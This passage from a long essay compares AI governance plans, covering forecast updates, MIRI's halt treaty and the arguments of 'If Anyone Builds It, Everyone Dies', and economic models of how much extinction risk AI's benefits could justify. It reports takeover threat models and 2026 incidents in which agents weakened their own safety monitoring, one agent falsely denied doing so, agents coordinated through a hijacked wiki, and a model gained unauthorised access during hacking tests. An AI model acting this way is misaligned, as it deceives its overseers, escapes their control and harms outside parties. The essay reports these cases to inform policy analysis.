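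The argument is sound if machines can do nearly everything and factories can build them that quickly, but not if some essential work still needs people or if mines and power stations can't keep up. The scenario's growth figures are therefore best read as what would happen without these bottlenecks.

Slower growth would make it harder to win support for the plan, though it would not undermine the plan's safety measures. Alexander tells accelerationists that the slow world would still be richer than the fast one they imagine, with triple-digit growth in the 2030s and a cure for cancer by 2035. If growth reached only 5%, governments would have far less money to compensate people who lost their jobs or companies that gave up their secrets.

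### What happens if AI progress stalls

If AI stopped improving on its own, a ban on intelligence explosions would do little harm because nobody could start one. Other parts of the plan would still have drawbacks, because companies would have published valuable research, countries would have built data centres designed to be destroyed if necessary, and governments would have gained powers over chips that the danger no longer justified. Alexander accepts that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

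Kokotajlo thinks a stall is unlikely because people have repeatedly said that AI would never acquire certain abilities, and it has usually acquired them within a few years. That record is evidence against confident predictions of a limit, but it can't rule one out. A government could reduce the harm from being wrong by preparing the inspection equipment now and restricting research only when AI systems came closer to automating it, but the group's own forecasts leave little time for this preparation.

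### Forecasts that changed faster than the plan

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match human experts, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

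Their forecasts moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier than those from April.

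In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a large change to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

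The forecast relies heavily on one company's progress, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The group's dates have also moved by years in both directions since 2025, and they could move again. But if the new dates are right, the schedule in *AI 2040* is already outdated, because its deal begins in 2029 and AI may by then have passed the level at which the plan would pause development.

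A deal would then have to come before the 2028 election, which makes it politically possible in the scenario. Kokotajlo estimates that even a crash programme to build transparent data centres would take six to 18 months, so the first agreement might have to rely on switching chips off. But countries would have built fewer chips by the time an earlier deal began, which would make a collapse less dangerous.

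Earlier dates may lower the chance of a deal, but this would raise the group's estimate of overall risk only slightly. If the risk is 70% without a deal and 15% with one, cutting the chance of a deal from 10% to 5% raises the total from about 65% to 67%. The increase is small because a deal was already unlikely, so most of the risk came from futures without one.

Even before the November forecast, Kokotajlo had decided that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because a breakthrough might come while the two countries were still negotiating. The critic Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does. In Gan's model, one country's restraint lets a rival catch up, and starting at home seems to carry that risk. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese companies copy so much from American ones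 that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States can begin without waiting for a treaty, but if Chinese companies can keep advancing on their own, it would give up part of its lead before China had agreed to anything.

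## The view that only a halt prevents catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, want governments to halt AI development before AI can automate it, and to wait as long as alignment takes, possibly decades. Plan A would pause later, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and let it advance again after a few years. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if built with anything like current techniques and understanding. They think people would lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

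### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that training does not give developers precise control over an AI's goals. Developers run an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers until the model behaves well on training tasks, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the model will pursue elsewhere. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy.

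The next premise is that small errors in an AI's goals matter much more once it is far more capable than people. Users can usually stop a current model if they dislike what it does. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal could resist, even without malice, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, describes two routes to extinction. An AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that leave out human survival. Both routes assume that a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they think people can limit a system's power however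 intelligent it is.

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there would be no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repair after launch. Researchers can test AI systems that are too weak to take over, but the first system strong enough to do so would be in a situation that no earlier test had reproduced. If its alignment failed, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Adler stresses in a review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider alignment impossible. They think people could solve it with enough attempts, so much of their pessimism comes from expecting only one.

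The argument needs all three premises. Suppose a reader thinks each has an 80% chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 95% each, it is about 86%. A reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still be much less certain of extinction than the book's title implies, though a 51% chance would still be alarming.

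Critics doubt that anyone can justify such high figures. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book makes an extraordinary claim and supports it with thought experiments and unexamined premises. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) likewise considers the matter open. Direct evidence about superintelligence can't exist before somebody builds one, so the lack of it counts against confidence in either direction. MIRI's case for a treaty also requires much less than certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

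### What the treaty would restrict

The draft treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are low by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models.

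Countries would enforce the limits much as they would under Plan A, by tracking chips and inspecting data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to perform 10²². A hidden cluster within the size limit could therefore still carry out training that the treaty requires countries to monitor.

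As under Plan A, better algorithms would gradually weaken limits on computing power. If a model needs *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

operations needed = *C* / *r*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of *r* = 3. At that rate, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months, and could do so unmonitored after about five and a half years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a later MIRI paper, cites estimates as high as 60, which would shorten the two periods to about four months and a year and a half. The same arithmetic applies to whatever model turns out to be dangerous, and eventually home computers would be enough to train it.

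The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. To detect banned research, governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but leaves open which research to ban.

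The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. If a country refused, they would start with export controls and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects, which Barnett says might require military force in extreme cases. The halt would have no fixed end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring.

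### A halt compared with other strategies

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the dangers of a halt and three alternatives:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
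| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In a national project, the American government would race to build superintelligence and use it to stop everyone else from building it. The risk of misuse is low because the government could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But it would have to stay ahead of China, avoid a war with China, align the AI and prevent anyone in the government from using the AI to seize power. Barnett and Scher think winning the race would not help, because a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whether the United States or China built it.

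Light regulation leaves private companies racing one another. Barnett and Scher expect rivals to steal the companies' models and terrorists to use openly released ones. They also doubt that governments would stay out of AI once it affected national security, so they don't expect light regulation to last.

Under mutual sabotage, the United States and China would each threaten to disrupt the other's AI projects if they went too far. This could slow AI development without requiring much trust between the two countries. But each country's projects would have to be open enough for the other to monitor and damage them, yet secure enough to keep terrorists out. If either country could no longer monitor the other's projects, the threat would stop working and one of them might attack early.

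Barnett and Scher call all three alternatives reckless. Their view is still conditional because they think a halt could prevent catastrophe, although they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. A halt would give researchers time to work on alignment, but a good outcome with superintelligence would still depend on their solving it.

The ratings are their own judgements, and they assume each strategy is already in place. The low risk under a halt therefore does not account for whether countries would agree to one. Yudkowsky has been gloomy about humanity's actual prospects. Kraus quotes a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

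### Why MIRI wants to stop before the danger is clear

For now, MIRI is asking for an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and equipment that governments would need to halt AI if they chose to. Barnett argues that governments could lose this option before they realise they need it, because training a model is much easier to control than running it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. A leading open model fits into about a terabyte, so it is easy to copy, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

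Barnett's definition of dangerous models includes those that couldn't cause a catastrophe themselves but could substantially help to develop others that could. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train it. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve less if AI could do the research.

Developers may already be close to that point. METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. That threshold differs from Barnett's definition, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure when a model meets the definition. MIRI sees this uncertainty as a reason to act early, though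 a critic could answer that a rule with no measurable trigger can justify stopping at any time.

### Whether alignment is on track

The case for a long halt depends on the claim that researchers will not solve alignment before companies build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers were failing at problems much easier than aligning superintelligence. Users could still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite efforts to prevent this.

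In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. It concedes that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

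METR staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

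This finding is reassuring about 2026 but worrying about later years, because a model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it becomes more capable, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether alignment and safeguards are improving. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

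Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could in principle reveal the model's goals. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The book's first premise therefore still partly holds, because researchers can read some of what a model is doing but can't yet verify its goals.

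Developers have also reported misbehaviour outside the laboratory. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents by mid-October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that the agents made an account that looked like the administrator's by swapping one letter for a Cyrillic one, and that OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for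 months before it became public.

Anthropic's models have caused similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this and other incidents on poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

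### The hopeful reading of the same evidence

Most of these incidents look like excessive persistence with an assigned task rather than a long-term plan against people. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and hides more important issues. Some failures also had ordinary causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

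Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An optimist can add that developers found these faults while they were still correctable. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Outside evaluators also see more than they used to, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risk for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

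Neither rate, four incidents in 481 million transcripts or nine in 43 runs, measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to break into outside systems. The much higher rate comes from runs that combined a hacking task with open internet access and no safeguards.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly all of the hopeful reading, because their argument already allows that people can find and fix faults in weak systems. They deny that this experience will carry over to the first system that can escape correction. Evidence that fixes for one generation of models kept working in much more capable ones would weaken their argument, especially if researchers could predict new faults before they appeared. The 2026 evidence does not show this. It supports the claim that nobody can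 yet demonstrate that a much more capable model would be safe, but not the claim that such a model would almost certainly kill everyone.

### Whether AI could do the alignment research

A short pause might be enough if AI systems could solve alignment, as Kokotajlo hopes they will. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous. People would also need to either align these systems first or get honest work out of misaligned ones, and MIRI doubts they could do either.

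Some AI systems may be capable enough to help researchers and still weak enough to control. Nobody knows how long AI would stay in that range, or whether researchers could recognise a wrong answer from a system that understood the subject better than they did. If they could reliably check its work, a halt might need to last only a few years. MIRI would still prepare for a halt lasting decades, because governments could end it early but might be unable to extend one planned for five years.

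### Whether countries could enforce a halt

Sceptics doubt that governments could maintain a halt for decades. Gan models a verified pause and finds that each country still has an incentive to advance in secret, though joint safety research weakens that incentive. MIRI and the AI Futures Project think inspectors could track the chips. MIRI adds that a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed. Its researchers think that the treaty would have worked technically if countries had adopted it in 2025, but that progress in AI could make it less effective.

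Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under START despite deep distrust. But the treaty is a less encouraging precedent for a long halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it had a 15-year limit and let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. A country that left an AI treaty on similar terms would still have its chips and could start training quickly, a danger Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If countries dismantled the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use.

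### Power and lost benefits

A government that tracks researchers and decides who may own computers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is much worse because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries.

Their comparison is most persuasive to readers who think companies might succeed at alignment. MIRI thinks they probably won't, in which case no human would control the superintelligence or rule as dictator. In their earlier ratings, Barnett and Scher also gave a halt and light regulation the same medium risk of a permanent bad regime. The better defence of the treaty is that a bad government might eventually fall, while extinction is permanent. This defence is weaker if surveillance makes the government impossible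 to remove.

Under the treaty, the United States would also lose its technological lead, and investors who had bet on better AI would be hurt. Scher and colleagues think these losses are worth accepting because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%, with far fewer lives at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that people whom superintelligence might have saved would die during a delay. The treaty allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so medical research could continue with narrow AI tools, but any cure that needed a much more capable general model would have to wait.

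## How much risk the benefits could justify

Anyone who rejects a long halt because it would delay cures is assuming that longer and richer lives are worth some danger. Bostrom and several economists have tried to calculate how much, and their answers range from a one-in-100,000 chance of human extinction to a 97% chance. The calculations take the danger as given and weigh the benefits against it, so most of the disagreement is about how to value wealth, long life and future people.

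### When to stop running a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI for as long as society wants. Each year the AI runs, the economy grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a chance δ of extinction. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀ × exp(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once, after which the survivors consume *c* every year.

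Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of a year of life at that level of consumption, with death counting as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to

exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

Running the AI a little longer costs an extra chance δ of losing a life worth *u*(*c*). In return, consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit adds *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility of consumption. The planner should stop when δ × *u*(*c*) has grown to equal *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), which means when

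*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and the next purchase matters less to them. Jones starts from the American practice of valuing a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption.

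Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, a figure that Jones made up for illustration. The planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic ("log") utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, a year of life is worth

6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀)

The value of a year of life reaches 10 when consumption has risen about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. Humanity's chance of surviving those years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on.

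The answer depends just as heavily on risk aversion, which in this model means how fast extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar if risk aversion is 1, as with log utility, and cuts it to a quarter if risk aversion is 2. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c*/*c*₀ − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner then runs the AI for about 4.5 years and accepts a risk of about 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a risk of about 2%.

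A risk aversion above 1 has this effect because it puts a ceiling on utility. On Jones's scale with a risk aversion of 2, a year of the average American's life has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Some readers will find that estimate far too low. The ceiling might rise as people invent new things to buy, since no amount of money could have bought modern medicine 1,000 years ago. Log utility has no ceiling, but it implies that infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

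Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But the formula with a risk aversion of 2 can't simply be applied to the whole world, because it implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or under $6,000 a year, has a life not worth living.

In this model, safety policy lowers δ, the yearly risk from using the AI. Under log utility, halving that risk from 2% to 1% changes the best decision from never using the AI to using it for 40 years, so people who want the growth have a strong reason to want the safety work too. But the planner may run a safer AI for so much longer that the total risk rises. With a risk aversion of 2, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the run from 4.5 years to 11 and raises the total risk from 4.4% to 5.3%.

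### What longer lives are worth

In Jones's second model, AI can extend lives as well as raise consumption. The planner decides once, at the start, whether to adopt AI permanently, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

| What AI brings | Near-log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
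|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and lives of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, the future is worth 325 in the model's units without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. The planner should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises the value of the future only to 350, because utility has a ceiling and people are already near it. Doubling life expectancy along with 10% growth raises the value to 458, because the ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of extra years of life. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live.

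This makes medicine the best argument for taking a large risk, but only if people couldn't get the same medical advances more safely. If specialised AI tools could double life expectancy without endangering anyone, people would already have longer lives when the planner decided whether to use the dangerous system. Only growth could then justify using it, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few percent for anyone with a risk aversion of 2 or more.

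Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the planner switches the AI off, which overstates the loss from stopping. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year and spread the risk over time. With near-log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to use the AI fell from 37 years to 15. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the planner would no longer use the AI at all. The difference was smaller when AI brought much faster growth, because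 ordinary growth then mattered less.

Houlden then let the planner pause for six months before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause cut that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It was worth taking only if risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3.3%, and in the worst cases it lowered that value by about 0.4%. Planners with higher risk aversion gained nothing from the pause because they intended to run the AI only briefly, so a slightly lower yearly risk barely reduced their total risk.

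For longer pauses, the risk fell by about 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would reduce a yearly risk of 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In 2025, Houlden reported that the code had not always found the best length of pause, and that with corrected code, pausing is better in some cases. In Houlden's analysis, AI also becomes safer automatically during a pause, but in practice somebody has to do the research.

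### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a stronger kind of transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain steps. Such AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability *p*₂. It is then misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. If it is aligned at first, there is still a probability *p*₄ that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change. The total risk is

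P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each step had a probability of 50%, the total would be about 19%, and a third of that would come from AI that was aligned at first. For instance, fast growth might slowly poison the environment, and an AI with fixed goals might refuse to change course.

Policy could change any of the four probabilities, but Growiec and Prettner think that lowering *p*₂ would mean giving up explosive growth. They argue that growth can explode only if AI makes the decisions, because human managers and officials are too slow and would hold the economy back. If people stay in charge, they avoid the danger of a takeover but get only moderately faster growth. This tradeoff is much harsher than the one the AI Futures Project describes, in which people keep control while the economy doubles every year.

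Growiec and Prettner find that with log utility, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, people should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. With a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about one in 100,000. If extinction were certain but delayed, the AI would be worth having only if humanity survived for at least 42 years under log utility, or 379 years with a risk aversion of 2.

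The one-in-100,000 figure depends on an extreme assumption about the value of life. The results behind it imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life would have no value. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the limit on acceptable risk to about 8%. That is still cautious, but it would allow some AI that is too risky under the original limit.

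Their scenarios also assume that misaligned AI in control would mean extinction or something nearly as bad. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economic models of this kind take for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If many people would survive a misaligned superintelligence, society could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

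### What safety is worth paying for

People who disagree about whether to build a dangerous AI can still agree that making it safer is worth a great deal. Under log utility, which makes people most willing to gamble, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should be willing to give up as much as 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the value of life, and using Jones's value lowers it only to about 80%. The calculation doesn't show that any amount of money could remove the risk.

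Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much spending might reduce the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

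In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. Longtermists argue for preventing catastrophes because so many people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it to set policy. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments currently spend. A legislator can therefore support a larger safety budget without settling how much future people matter.

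### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly leaves wealth aside and counts the years that people alive today can expect to live. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone will die of something if medicine doesn't improve.

The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now, with a probability *x* that everyone dies at once, gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 if

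*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit depends on how much longer people would live and how good those years would be. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one-third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the limit would be two-thirds.

Average life expectancy can rise even if most people die. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, so it would pass the test. Bostrom could reply that if nobody knows who will survive, each person faces the same gamble as before. But most people would probably still refuse, which suggests they care about something besides their own expected years.

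Some of that reluctance could come from risk aversion about length of life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from research on health choices, in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. For the choice between 40 years and 1,400, his middle estimate lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. But people might feel quite differently about living for centuries than they do about ordinary medical choices.

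### How long to wait for safer AI

Launching now or never are not the only options. In Bostrom's basic model of delay, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year before launch and *m*₁ of 0.07% a year after a successful one, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *r*. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

or immediately, if the risk is already lower than that.

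If the risk is 50%, half of the 2.5% of people who die during a year's delay would have lived through a launch, so waiting lowers the average person's chance of reaching a very long life by 1.25 percentage points. If safety work reduces the risk by a hundredth of its level each year, the risk falls from 50% to 49.5% in the first year, which is too little to justify waiting. If safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the risk falls by five points in the first year, and waiting is clearly better.

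Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50%, very slow progress favours launching at once, at the full 50% risk, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. Very fast progress favours launching after a year, when the risk is about 0.5% and little safety work remains. Progress that cuts the risk by 10% a year favours launching after about nine years, at a risk of 19%.

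In the model, governments therefore have a strong reason to speed up safety research. With an initial risk of 50%, raising safety progress from 1% a year to 10% increases life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though people wait nine years longer for the launch. A policy that delayed the launch without speeding up safety work would reduce life expectancy.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain and assumes that this research uses the same computing power that makes AI more capable. Under that assumption, the value of an extra month depends partly on how much computing power developers give to safety research during the pause.

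Bostrom doubts that safety progress would be steady. He expects the fastest gains just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they fully release it, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system powerful enough to help so much might already be able to escape, which would make the most productive period for safety work too dangerous to use.

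When the risk is unknown, the length of the pause should depend on test results. Bostrom models a series of tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if someone is willing and able to stop a launch after a bad result, and a law could give a regulator that power.

Medical progress made without superintelligence would also lower the risk of dying while waiting for it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that such progress will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Governments that want more time for safety could therefore fund research on ageing, which would be worth having even if superintelligence never came.

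Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. For example, an exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. A pause meant to be short might also become permanent if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

### How much the future counts

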